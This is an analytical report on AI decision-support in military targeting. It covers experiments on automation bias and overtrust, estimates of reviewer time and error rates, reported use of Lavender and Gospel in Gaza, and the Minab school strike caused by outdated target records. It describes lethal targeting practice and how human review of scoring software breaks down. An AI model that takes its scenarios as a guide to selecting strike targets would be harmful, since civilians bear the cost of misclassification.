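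In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) made the answer much harder to check. Participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot had told them it was fallible, but they did not know that its answers were random.

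When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58% of the time in a laboratory experiment with 135 people and 67% of the time in an online experiment with 423. Accuracy fell from 72% for first answers to 54% after the robot disagreed in the laboratory, and from 65% to 41% online. An online participant who always deferred to the robot when it disagreed would have been right about 35% of the time, because the robot was wrong whenever it contradicted a correct answer.

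When the robot agreed with them, participants who kept their answer became about 16 percentage points more confident, even though its agreement was random and so no evidence that they were right. An analyst who made the same mistake as the software might likewise become more certain of it. Participants were more cautious about changing "civilian" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "civilian", and those who were surer of their first answer were more likely to keep it.

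The researchers stress that their task does not resemble real military target identification, and neither group was a military sample. Still, the contrast with West Point suggests that people resist wrong advice better when they can look at the evidence again. If so, targets proposed from phone records should worry commanders more than tanks marked in images, because someone reviewing a proposal based on phone records often cannot directly check whether the software is right.

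In both experiments, people gave their own answer before they received advice. An analyst who reviews Maven's detections sees the software's label from the start, which may make an independent judgment harder. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested a situation closer to the analyst's with 81 trainee officers in Australia. Each acted as a gunner protecting colleagues and watched clips of a stranger who took out a weapon, a camera or a phone. Some clips carried a correct AI label, some a wrong one and some none.

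The labels made no significant difference to whether the trainees shot. After 54 people had taken part, the researchers suspected that the footage was too clear for anyone to need a label, so they darkened and blurred it for another 27. The labels still had no significant effect, though a moderate effect could go undetected in a group of 27.

Ignoring the labels did not make the trainees accurate. The study's published estimates imply that, in the clear footage, trainees correctly held fire only about a third of the time when a stranger in military clothing was holding a camera, whether the label was right or wrong. Many therefore shot someone the label had correctly described, much as the crew of the Vincennes reportedly did. People also make such mistakes without AI. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Warfare and Its Implications for Behavioral Ethics* describes an American drone attack, apparently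 carried out without AI, that killed ten civilians. The Air Force's inspector general blamed confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for what one already believes.

### Soldiers and a replica targeting system

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, reports the largest military experiment on this question. It tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real decision-support system for targeting. The abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, meaning that participants tended to distrust the system rather than defer to it, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage.

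*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports the findings of a study that Shereshevsky helped conduct. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software. More detailed information removed this gap. Shereshevsky found no evidence of automation bias and criticises legal scholars for assuming it without testing, but he cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

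This is the best evidence so far against the idea that soldiers automatically approve whatever software proposes. But being willing to approve a strike is different from being able to spot a wrong target. Someone might approve 70% of an analyst's proposals and 60% of the software's without being able to tell which proposals in either group were wrong. A fuller explanation could help a reviewer find a mistake, or it could just make the proposal more persuasive. According to the abstract, explanations led to more thoughtful evaluations, which favours the first possibility.

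People may also be more careful in an experiment than in a war. According to a reader's comment on Schneier on Security, the paper found that participants who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. If that is right, reviewers may become less cautious after an attack on their own side.

AI advice may sway people partly because it is advice, whatever its source. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American cadets worked with either a robot or a human adviser for three months, then chose how to trade soldiers' lives against civilians' lives in an imaginary war. After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their choice, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed again. The study shows how easily advice can move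 people, but not how often it misleads them, because the dilemma had no correct answer and no group went without advice.

Reviewers' own standards can change too. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports that participants who had classified images with help from a biased AI kept making the same errors after the help stopped, and that the bias spread to ambiguous images. The task was civilian, but the result suggests another way classification drift could happen. An analyst who has spent months reviewing a system's proposals might come to identify fighters the way the system does, and would then be poor at catching its errors.

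### Individual bias or an organisation's expectations?

A reviewer who approves a wrong target may have trusted the software too much or followed instructions to trust it. Kahn and colleagues argue that if staff rely on AI more than its accuracy warrants because they are following standard procedures, the cause lies with the senior officers responsible for those procedures. In that case, training reviewers to be more sceptical would achieve little unless they were also allowed to act on their doubts.

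Reviewers can be pushed to approve classifications without being explicitly told to. Suppose a unit expects each reviewer to clear 150 files per shift, and a rejection needs a written explanation while an approval takes one click. A reviewer who knows exactly how reliable the software is may still approve doubtful cases near the end of the shift. Nadibaidze and colleagues warn that people can then formally make the decision without thinking critically enough about it.

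War on the Rocks (2026) puts most of the responsibility on institutions. It argues that doctrine, the atmosphere commanders create and the criteria for evaluating staff determine whether people treat judgment as a duty or as a source of delay. It also describes a "triage trap", in which a system filters out the alternatives and presents a single best target, so that even a sceptical officer can't consider the other options.

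The Israeli experiment gives some indirect support to the institutional explanation. If soldiers tend to distrust AI when they are free to refuse, then very high approval rates in wartime are more likely to come from orders, workload or limited information than from uncritical trust in the software. Researchers could test this directly by giving two groups the same files and software but setting a quota for only one. Kahn and colleagues suggest studying the question in experiments with teams.

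### Minutes per target

Suppose 20 reviewers each spend ten hours a day checking proposed targets, a total of 12,000 minutes. They have 12 minutes for each target if the software proposes 1,000 a day, and four minutes if it proposes 3,000.

The time left for checking shrinks even faster. If opening a file and reading the proposal takes three minutes, the reviewer has nine minutes left at the lower volume and one at the higher. One minute may be enough to judge whether the software's reasons look plausible, but not to search a business register, look for a recent satellite image or call someone who knows the district.

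If a proper independent check takes 30 minutes, the team can complete 400 a day. That covers 40% of the targets at the lower volume and 13% at the higher. The team could check the lowest-scoring proposals first, since these are the most likely to be wrong. But it would then miss a doctor or a relative who has a high score because their phone records closely resemble a fighter's.

At 20 seconds per target, the same team could approve 36,000 targets a day. CIGI's *AI at War* cites a report by +972 Magazine and Local Call that Israeli officers often spent less than 20 seconds checking a target proposed by Lavender. However, Kahn and colleagues think reports of checks lasting only seconds were probably wrong.

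Few experiments have measured how much time pressure increases reliance on AI in this kind of work. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to change their answer after AI advice in the harder rounds. Those rounds combined time pressure with pictures that hid more of the aircraft, so the result does not isolate the effect of time pressure. The survey also did not measure how reliance changes after many hours of work.

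Shereshevsky considers scale a deeper risk than automation bias. He compares a human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year with an AI system that finds 50 a day. Armed forces have often left lawful targets alone, partly because they lacked the capacity to attack them all. Careful reviewers would not restore that restraint, because they would have no legal reason to reject the additional targets.

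### How many errors get through?

Suppose reviewers check the software's proposals in the invented population of 2.3 million, and at each threshold they reject half of the false positives and approve every correctly identified fighter.

| | High threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters approved | 27,000 | 28,500 |
| Civilians proposed | 4,540 | 22,700 |
| Civilians approved | 2,270 | 11,350 |
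| Civilian share of approved targets | 8% | 28% |

Review halves the number of civilians on each list, but it does not make up for the lower threshold. The reviewed low-threshold list still contains 2.5 times as many civilians as the unreviewed high-threshold list. Reviewers would have to catch 90% of the false positives on the low-threshold list to reduce the number of civilians to 2,270, the number on the reviewed high-threshold list.

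Human reviewers would probably catch fewer than half of the wrong classifications, because the low threshold also gives them 62% more files to read. If the extra work reduced the share they caught from 50% to 30%, they would approve 15,890 civilians as targets. A commander who lowers the threshold because a human checks every target may therefore also weaken that check.

A second reviewer helps only if they make different mistakes from the first. If the second recognizes half of the civilians the first missed, 1,135 civilians are still misclassified at the high threshold. If both reviewers look at the same phone records and reason the same way, the second may recognize almost none of them, because the remaining civilians are the ones whose records look most suspicious.

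Reviewers also reject real targets. If they rejected one fighter in ten at the high threshold, they would turn away 2,700 fighters along with the 2,270 civilians, and more than half of their rejections would be mistakes. A commander who audited only the rejections might decide that the reviewers were too cautious, even though they had kept half the civilians off the list.

Better software can make reviewers less alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose an improvement cuts wrong proposals from 140 to 50 per 1,000, but reviewers then catch only 20% of them instead of 50%. The improvement is still worthwhile because the number of errors that get through falls from 70 to 40, but reviewers now catch only 10 errors per 1,000 proposals instead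 of 70.

Outsiders cannot judge reviewers by their approval rate without knowing how many of the proposals were wrong. At the high threshold, perfect reviewers would approve 86% of proposals, and reviewers who caught half of the false positives would approve 93%. At the low threshold, perfect reviewers would approve 56%. An approval rate of 90% could therefore reflect fairly careful work in a campaign that used the high threshold, but serious failure in one that used the low threshold.

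## What is known about Israel's target-generating systems in Gaza?

Unnamed Israeli intelligence officers have said the army knew that about one in ten of the people marked by Lavender, its targeting software in Gaza, had been marked by mistake. They also said that for a suspected junior fighter, an officer might spend 20 seconds confirming that the target was male. The Israeli military rejects this account and says that Lavender is a database and that an analyst independently verifies every target. Israel had still not given outsiders access to the systems in 2025, according to Sylvia (2025), so judging the dispute depends largely on how far to trust each side's description.

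### Who the sources are

Most of the early detail comes from two investigations by +972 Magazine and its Hebrew sister site, Local Call. The first, *‘A mass assassination factory’* (November 2023), drew on seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence and dealt mainly with buildings. The second, Abraham's *‘Lavender’* (April 2024), quoted six officers who had served in the war and had first-hand experience of using AI to generate human targets. The Guardian also reported the officers' accounts, but +972 had shared them with the paper (Fortune, 2024), so its report is not independent corroboration.

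Dwoskin (2024) interviewed more than a dozen people and obtained documents for the Washington Post report *Israel Built An 'AI Factory' For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza*. The report supports some of +972's claims, though the same officers may have spoken to both outlets, and it complicates others.

Cox, a former military lawyer who commented on Elliott's article, reasonably warns that unnamed sources may be biased or poorly informed. But few insiders will give their names, because Israel makes it a crime to describe military technology without permission. The sources are also not all critics. Abraham told GIJN that some are whistleblowers, while others talk openly because they think everything Israel has done in the war is justified. Two of the officers in the Lavender article defend relying on the software, so they have less reason than critics to invent the practice. One of them said he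 trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

### What each system does

Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings and other structures as targets. It draws on drone footage, intercepted communications, open sources and data on people's movements, according to RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI*. A former officer told Dwoskin that image-recognition software did a week's work in 30 minutes by searching thousands of satellite photographs for a fabric that Hamas used to hide digging for buried rockets. Dwoskin also describes Gospel as an umbrella system that collects estimates from hundreds of algorithms, apparently including Lavender. If so, the usual description of Gospel as the system for buildings and Lavender as the system for people is oversimplified.

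Lavender gives people scores from 1 to 100. Dwoskin's sources say a score could rise if a person's name appeared in Hamas's own files, which is much stronger evidence of membership than a change of phone. They date the program to 2020, whereas Abraham's sources say the army developed it for the current war.

Human Rights Watch confirmed that Israel uses a tool that alerts officers when a target reaches a particular place, such as home, which is what Where's Daddy? reportedly does. The organization could not confirm other technical details.

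Much less is known about the other programs. Dwoskin names Alchemist as one of several algorithmic tools but does not explain what it does. Elliott cites the Israeli academics Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, who say that Fire Factory combines two phases of the targeting cycle, target development and the choice of weapons, for targets that officers have already authorised. Elliott thinks this removes a necessary barrier between the staff who identify targets and those who plan attacks. Cox replies that the two groups routinely work side by side, and that separating them would put civilians at greater risk.

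The best-known claim about the speed of these systems comes from Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli military. In a Ynet interview that The Jewish Press (2024) dates to 30 June 2023, he discussed the targeting directorate set up a few years earlier. He said the military had at times created 50 targets a year in Gaza, but that "the machine" produced 100 a day in the May 2021 war.

Kohavi's figures imply a 730-fold increase, but he was comparing quiet periods with a short war, when analysts would have worked faster anyway. At his rate, the whole war would have produced about 1,000 new targets, while Colonel Yoav of Unit 8200 credited his unit's methods with 200. The two men may have counted different things. Neither figure measures how many of the targets were correct.

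### From a few dozen commanders to the whole military wing

According to Abraham's sources, before October 2023 the Israeli military used "human target" to mean a senior operative whom it could kill at home even with civilians nearby. An officer had to cross-check evidence of the person's role, find the home and establish when the person was there. This was feasible because the list had only a few dozen names.

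Hamas-led militants killed around 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October. The Israeli army then designated every operative in Hamas's military wing as a human target, whatever their rank. It did not know who most of them were, so it used Lavender to identify them. A senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., said Israel had not routinely tracked junior members before the war.

Four of the officers said that Lavender marked some 37,000 people as suspected militants. B. described this as the peak and said the number changed constantly with the definition of an operative. The military denied that any such kill list existed. Even by the officers' account, 37,000 is the number of potential targets, not the number of people attacked.

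The figure is also hard to reconcile with a 10% error rate. If 90% of the 37,000 were militants, the list contained 33,300 militants. Israel estimated that Hamas had about 30,000 members in Gaza, according to +972 Magazine. Palestinian Islamic Jihad's fighters could make up the difference, but unless there were many thousands of them, Lavender would have had to find nearly every member of both groups. If the estimate of Hamas's size was roughly right, the error rate at the peak was therefore probably above 10%.

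The officers disagree about how long the widest category lasted. Abraham reports that the army approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war. One officer said everyone on the lists went into the tracking systems a few weeks later, when ground troops entered Gaza. But another said the mass bombing of junior militants took place only in the first week or two and stopped mainly to save bombs. The officers may have served in different units, which could explain the difference, as RUSI notes that targeting procedures are believed to vary between sectors and commanders. Abraham's sources said that by April 2024 the army had stopped generating junior targets in bulk for attacks on homes.

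### Who counted as a Hamas operative

Someone who had worked with the team that trained Lavender told Abraham that its training data included employees of Hamas's Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. He said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers. He thought this made the software more likely to select civilians whose communications resembled those of these workers.

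This is the only direct report of a change in training labels. B.'s account is consistent with it, though he did not mention training data. He recalled periods when a broader definition led the system to propose civil defence workers and police officers as targets. He said these people helped Hamas's government but did not really endanger soldiers.

B. also said that on days without enough high-scoring targets, officers attacked at a lower threshold, and superiors kept shouting for more targets. He did not give the scores, and the reported 10% error rate may not apply to those days.

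Abraham's article is also inconsistent about what the 10% means. In one passage, staff checked a sample for affiliation with Hamas, but in another the 10% are people outside its military wing. The second description is more favourable to the system, because the other 90% would all be in the military wing.

Some mistakes may not have shown up in the sample. According to B., most of Lavender's errors involved a militant who had given his phone to a son, a brother or somebody else. The software might score the militant correctly but lead the air force to the wrong person. In Wolf's scheme, this is a failure of identification rather than classification, and analysts who only checked whether the named person belonged to Hamas would miss it. Lavender also reportedly flagged militants' relatives by mistake, as well as people who shared a name and nickname with an operative.

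### Twenty seconds or five hours

Once the army had approved the lists, officers had to treat Lavender's judgment that someone was a junior militant almost as an order, Abraham's sources said. The only check on the person's status was to confirm that he was male, for example by listening to his voice. Since the army believed the military wings had no women, a woman on the list was probably a mistake. The check would catch the error if a militant had given his phone to his wife, but it would not catch a civilian man listed by mistake, such as a son who had been given his father's phone. B. said he spent 20 seconds on each target and checked dozens a day.

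Dwoskin reports a wider range of vetting times, from three minutes to five hours. About 300 soldiers worked around the clock in the target centre, and many of the analysts had to vet proposals from Gospel and Lavender. Before the war, a Lavender prediction had to be validated by two pieces of intelligence from human sources. Two people said the army cut this to one when the war began. One soldier said that poorly trained soldiers in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people with no corroboration. Another person said that at certain times the only corroboration required was that the target was male.

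Kahn and colleagues doubt the reports of checks lasting seconds, citing only Dwoskin's article in a footnote. They argue that Lavender's use instead reflected the levels of confidence that Israeli commanders had accepted. The article partly supports them, since the three minutes it reports is much longer than 20 seconds. But it also reports that sometimes the only check was whether the target was male, which fits B.'s account. Practice probably varied with the unit, the week and the target's rank. One of Abraham's officers said that full verification was worth the time only for senior commanders.

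Their other point, about the levels of confidence commanders accepted, does not contradict the officers, because Abraham's sources also say that the army knew the error rate and accepted it.

Some of the information was also out of date. Soldiers used facial recognition to match photographs of people in their homes with images of Hamas members in Lavender's database. One soldier told Dwoskin that the matches appeared accurate, but an accurate match could identify someone who had since left Hamas, and some of the soldier's colleagues worried that nobody had confirmed that these people were still active members.

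Senior commanders may have been unable to catch these errors because, according to a former senior official, the reports they received did not show whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or a human source. An internal audit had found that some of the Arabic-language software misinterpreted slang. For instance, Hamas operatives often used the word for watermelon to mean a bomb, and the software could not distinguish this use from talk about fruit.

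### Attacks on homes

Abraham's sources said the army preferred to attack suspected militants at home because its surveillance could easily link people to a family house. In the first two weeks, officers entered several thousand people into Where's Daddy? and other tracking systems. These people included members of Hamas's Nukhba special forces, Hamas anti-tank operatives and anyone who had entered Israel on 7 October. The list then grew, and one officer recalled adding about 1,200 people on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. He said senior officers did not make such decisions.

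An alert could be hours old by the time of the attack. In one case, officers believed a target was home at 8 p.m., and the air force bombed the house at 3 a.m., after he had moved his family elsewhere. Two other families with children were in the building. Three officers said they had witnessed a strike on a family home that turned out not to contain the target.

Officers also needed an estimate of how many civilians were inside a building. Abraham describes software that took the number of people living in a home before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood that had supposedly left. If half had left, a household of ten counted as five, even if displaced relatives had moved in. A soldier told Dwoskin about a similar method that estimated the occupancy of around 50 buildings from the number of phones connecting to a nearby tower. A building was marked green if its estimated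 occupancy was 25% or less. The method missed children without phones and people whose phone batteries were dead. In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found what looked like related data, apparently published by mistake on an Israeli military website. The population figures in the data, which covered 620 blocks of Gaza, were consistent with a ten-year-old census.

The officers said that rules set in advance allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, though the limit changed. Lavender's error rate therefore cannot be inferred from the death toll. If ten strikes each killed one correctly identified fighter and three relatives, three-quarters of the dead would be civilians even though the software had made no mistakes. Dwoskin reports that by December 2024 Gaza's health officials had counted 45,000 dead, more than half of them women and children. The officials did not separate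 fighters from civilians, and Israel disputes their data.

The army could have learned more by checking who had died. According to Abraham's sources, it stopped checking for junior targets to save time, and officers often did not know whether the target was among the dead. RUSI found no sign that the military was trying to learn from its strikes, although journalists' reports and the military's own surveillance would have made many deaths fairly easy to verify. Without these checks, engineers would have had little reliable evidence for correcting the model.

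### Buildings and "power targets"

+972 Magazine's sources divide the structures Israel attacked into four categories. Tactical targets include weapons stores, rocket launchers and headquarters. Underground targets are mainly tunnels, some beneath homes. The third category is the family homes of suspected militants. "Power targets" are residential towers and public buildings such as universities, banks and government offices.

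On 11 October 2023, the Israeli military announced that 1,329 of its first 2,687 targets, about half, were power targets. It had attacked nine such buildings in the whole 2021 war. Sources who had worked on these targets said the main aim was to shock Gaza's population into putting pressure on Hamas. They described looking for towers where half a floor had some link to Hamas, such as a spokesperson's office. Omer Tishler, the air force's chief of staff, told reporters that every attack had a legitimate military target, but also said the air force had attacked whole neighbourhoods "on a large scale and not in a surgical manner".

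Before the war, army procedure was to attack power targets only after their residents had left. +972 found at least two cases in which the air force destroyed residential towers without warning. The magazine assumes the towers were power targets but cannot show it.

It is also unclear how much Gospel had to do with this category. Human Rights Watch, relying on media reports, says that Gospel identifies power targets, among others. But the army first publicly used the category in Gaza in 2014, seven years before Gospel's first operational use. The software may have made it easier to find a Hamas connection in more towers, but it did not create the rule that such a connection was enough to make a tower a target.

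Gospel is more clearly connected to the number of attacks. Israel struck 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war, about 430 a day, compared with 1,500 in 11 days in 2021, about 136 a day. Sources told +972 that in earlier wars the air force had run out of targets of military value at a rate of 100 to 200 a day. According to Dwoskin, the military announced on 2 November 2023 that Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets. One member of the targeting directorate described working through a checklist and being judged on how many targets the team produced.

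Officers also widened target categories in ways that required no software. AURDIP's *Bomb the area, gas the tunnels*, a copy of another +972 report, describes attacks on vehicles leaving the site of a strike. The attackers had no specific intelligence about who was inside but assumed a senior Hamas figure might be escaping.

### The military's account

The fullest official reply is an explainer that the Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) published in June 2024 and last updated on 19 October 2026. It describes Gospel as a tool that suggests physical objects for an analyst to research. The analyst must examine the suggestion independently, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target. The IDF describes Lavender as a "general-purpose database" that organises existing intelligence on members of armed groups, and says that being listed in it is not enough to make someone a target.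 It says an operational commander then decides on each strike after an individual assessment of the likely harm to civilians. Space War reported that a military spokesman, Shoshani, likewise said every intelligence target needs the approval of an intelligence officer and a field commander.

Mimran and Dahan defend the process in similar terms. They call the tools a very preliminary stage, after which lawyers and more senior intelligence officers review the proposals. Elliott reports Mimran as saying that these reviewers sometimes send proposals back.

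Some of the military's statements are hard to reconcile. In a reply to the Guardian, reproduced by the AI Incident Database, it denied using any AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". Yet in a February 2023 lecture that Human Rights Watch analysed, Colonel Yoav had presented a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". The tool may not have been Lavender, but the denial covered any such system. The military also came to describe Gospel more modestly. In November 2023 it promoted Gospel as a way to "produce targets at a fast pace", and the following month OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reported the military's claim that AI was selecting many targets in real time. After the Lavender article appeared, the military shifted its emphasis to analysts who use the tools as aids.

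The explainer mostly describes what the regulations require, whereas the officers describe what they did in the first weeks of the war, so Elliott thinks both accounts could be largely true. In his reconstruction, the army built the tools to help analysts, then used them to validate targets under the pressure of October 2023. Dwoskin's reporting fits this well. One of her sources said that analysts were supposed to do intelligence work after Lavender proposed a target, but that the army first halved this work and then sometimes cut all of it.

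Elliott's own evidence of haste is weaker. He calculates that Israel struck 36 targets an hour during the first 100 hours and estimates that perhaps ten military lawyers were on duty to review them, which would leave each lawyer about 17 minutes per target. But staff had probably prepared files on many of these targets before the war, and those 100 hours came before the reported approval of Lavender's lists. Cox adds that the law does not require a lawyer to review every file.

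Two disclosures from 2025 give the officers' account some indirect support. In September, Microsoft cut off some of Unit 8200's cloud services after +972 Magazine revealed that the army had stored millions of intercepted Palestinian phone calls on the company's servers. The stored calls support the claim that Israel collects data on much of the population, but not the claims about how officers used Lavender's scores. +972 also reported that a classified army database listed only about one in four detainees from Gaza as militants, so Israeli forces evidently detained many people who were not fighters even by the army's own records. However, they may have detained people on weaker suspicion than they needed for an airstrike, so the figure is not an estimate of Lavender's error rate.

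### Which changes came from commanders?

The reports attribute nearly all the changes in target categories to people.

| Reported change | Who made it | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Every member of the military wing became a target | Army leadership | Abraham |
| Training data included civil defence workers | Staff who trained Lavender | Abraham |
| Lower threshold when targets ran short | Officers under pressure from superiors | Abraham |
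| One human source instead of two | Army leadership | Dwoskin |
| No corroboration in some cases | Soldiers in the Gaza division | Dwoskin |
| Towers attacked as "power targets" | Army leadership, by 2014 | +972 Magazine |
| Civilians marked because their data resembled a militant's | Lavender | Abraham |

Observers who otherwise disagree also hold people responsible for any targeting failures. David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, cautioned against assuming that the software had "almost supernatural powers". He argued in The National's *Israel's AI targeting of Gaza criticised for potential analytical errors* (2024) that if things were going wrong, the cause was bad rules, not malfunctioning machines. RUSI concludes that Israel used AI to expand and speed up targeting rather than to refine it, and blames any inaccuracy on human choices.

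But the wider rule probably could not have had its full effect without Lavender, because Israel did not know who most of Hamas's junior members were. It is less clear whether having the software also made commanders more willing to adopt the rule. In Abraham's account, the order came first, and the army then turned to Lavender because it had too many people to find. But Dwoskin's sources say the program had existed since 2020, and in a 2021 book Yossi Sariel promoted machines that could generate tens of thousands of targets. Senior officers may therefore have known in October 2023 that such an order was practical. The shock of the Hamas attack could also explain the order by itself, and no published document shows what the commanders considered.

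### What each account would mean in law

Extending the list to junior fighters is probably not the most serious legal problem, because every member of Hamas's military wing is a lawful target under the membership rule that the United States favours. The ICRC would exclude members without a combat role. The IDF explainer also defines members of an organised armed group as targets without mentioning rank, so the two accounts largely agree on this rule. Attacking members at home with their families raises a separate question of proportionality.

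The reported training labels are harder to defend. Civil defence workers and ordinary police officers outside the military wing are civilians unless they take a direct part in hostilities. In the orders the officers described, commanders had not declared them lawful targets as a class. If Lavender flagged them because of its training data and nobody checked, the army would have attacked people its own rule did not cover.

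Lowering the threshold to keep up the pace of attacks would also be hard to justify. The certainty an attacker needs may depend on how urgent the decision is and how much harm a mistake would cause, but a shortage of targets changes neither. Human Rights Watch objects more broadly that scoring a whole population reverses the presumption of civilian status. That seems too strong if analysts use the score only to decide where to look, but it reasonably describes what happens when a high score is enough for an attack.

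The strongest legal objection concerns verification. The army had earlier required two human sources, which shows that it had considered more checks practicable, at least with a shorter list. One of the officers Abraham interviewed argued that in war there is no time to investigate every junior militant. This might excuse a hurried check on a rocket crew about to fire, but there is usually time for an analyst to review the file of a suspected fighter asleep at home. Elliott similarly points out that in the first days of the bombing, Israel had no ground troops in Gaza to protect and the main threat was rocket fire.

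If the military's account is correct, Lavender's error rate would matter much less, because the legality of each attack would depend on the evidence the analyst had gathered and the harm expected. A civilian could still die because of a reasonable mistake. The required procedure should also have left a file on each person attacked, with intelligence beyond the Lavender score and the name of the officer who approved the attack. An investigator could take a random sample of those files from October and November 2023 and check how many contained that intelligence before the strike.

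## Why was a school in Minab still classified as a military site?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, US cruise missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab. American targeting records still listed the building as part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) naval base, although it had been separate from the base for about nine years. In Gaza, Israeli commanders reportedly widened their rule for whom they could attack. At Minab the rule was sound, since an enemy naval base is a military objective, but the record for the school building was wrong.

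Most accounts of how this happened come from unnamed officials, because the Pentagon has not released the findings of its inquiry.

### From naval base to school

Satellite images from 2013 show the school building and the base in the same compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to SAN's *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*, which summarises a CNN report. A September 2026 Bloomberg investigation, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school*, dates the completion of the walls and entrances to 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The military watchtowers near the building had also gone, according to The Jerusalem Post, citing The New York Times.

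The school was not hidden. Reuters found it in Iranian business listings, and an image from December 2025 shows dozens of people apparently playing in its yard, according to Sofokleous10's *CNN* (2026), a Greek version of the CNN report.

At least one American analyst noticed the change and, in 2019, recorded it in a digital intelligence tool, but that tool had no link to the database the military uses to develop targets. Bloomberg first reported this in June, in an article the Los Angeles Times published as *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). Staff reviewed the same building several more times over the following years, but nobody corrected the database.

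Two Tomahawk missiles hit the building and its grounds, according to Bloomberg's September investigation. The Associated Press reports only "at least one" American missile in *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). President Trump suggested that Iran might have fired the missile, but neither Iran nor Israel has Tomahawks, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) pointed out in March. By then a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. According to The New York Times (2026), it found that officers at US Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA).

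Counts of the dead differ. Bloomberg gives more than 150, including at least 123 children. Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026) reports that United Nations investigators counted 157, also including 123 children, and that a local prosecutor counted 156, including 120 children. Many news reports cite Iranian state media for a higher toll of 168 children and 14 adults. In November, however, a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026), cited Iran's Press TV for a total of 168 dead, including 123 children. The higher toll may have come from mistaking this total for the number of children.

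Admiral Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress in May that the inquiry was "complex" because the school was on an active Iranian cruise missile base (Stewart and Zengerle, Reuters, 2026). This could explain why the military wanted to attack the site, but the fence and separate entrance suggest that the school was beside the working part of the base.

### MIDB and MARS

The main American target database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), dates from the 1980s, and staff often have to enter information by hand. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, said MIDB had "long-standing deficiencies" and could not meet current needs. The Pentagon is replacing it with the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS), which automates more of the work, but the change is years behind schedule and both systems are now in use.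 The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, still treats MIDB as authoritative, according to Bloomberg's June report.

MIDB is also the national database for no-strike lists, so the target list and the no-strike list depended on the same update. If staff never entered the school in MIDB, comparing the two lists would probably not have revealed the mistake.

At least two tools in which analysts comment on satellite images have historically had no connection to MIDB, so an analyst could comment on an image without changing what a targeting officer saw. The New York Times reported that the analyst who noticed the school told one other person, but it is not clear what that person did.

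Outdated targeting records are a familiar problem. In the mid-2010s, some American targeting data on Syria was 10 or 20 years old, and intelligence staff worked double shifts to update it. In 2017, the agencies began to update several thousand target records on North Korea, using new satellite images and other intelligence. The work took more than a year.

Analysts also tried to update the Iranian records but did not finish before the war. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) summarises CNN's finding that analysts started with mobile and higher-threat targets and left fixed sites until later. This order makes military sense because a missile launcher can move in an hour and a naval base cannot, but it is a poor way to find civilians. People can convert a barracks into a school without changing its coordinates, so a fixed site's record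 can seem safe to leave alone even when it is out of date.

### Warnings and optional checks

According to CNN's three sources, the system for developing targets contained alerts that some intelligence was years old and needed rechecking. Sofokleous10 adds that staff needed a senior officer's approval to put such a site on the strike list. Senior commanders gave that approval. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets for the start of the war, and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school. Central Command declined to comment on CNN's report, citing the inquiry.

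If CNN's sources are right, missing data only partly explains the classification, because someone also chose to accept an old record. But the alert apparently showed only that the information was old, not that the building had become a school. A commander who saw the same alert on hundreds of sites could not have told which ones had changed. Nobody has published the number of alerts or how many flagged sites turned out to be civilian.

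American doctrine includes an optional intelligence review called target vetting, in which staff look at new images and settle disagreements about what a site is. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg it would be "unthinkable" to skip it for the opening day of a campaign. Central Command did vet targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it started this particular process, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. He also called targeting a neglected career and said that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to fill posts.

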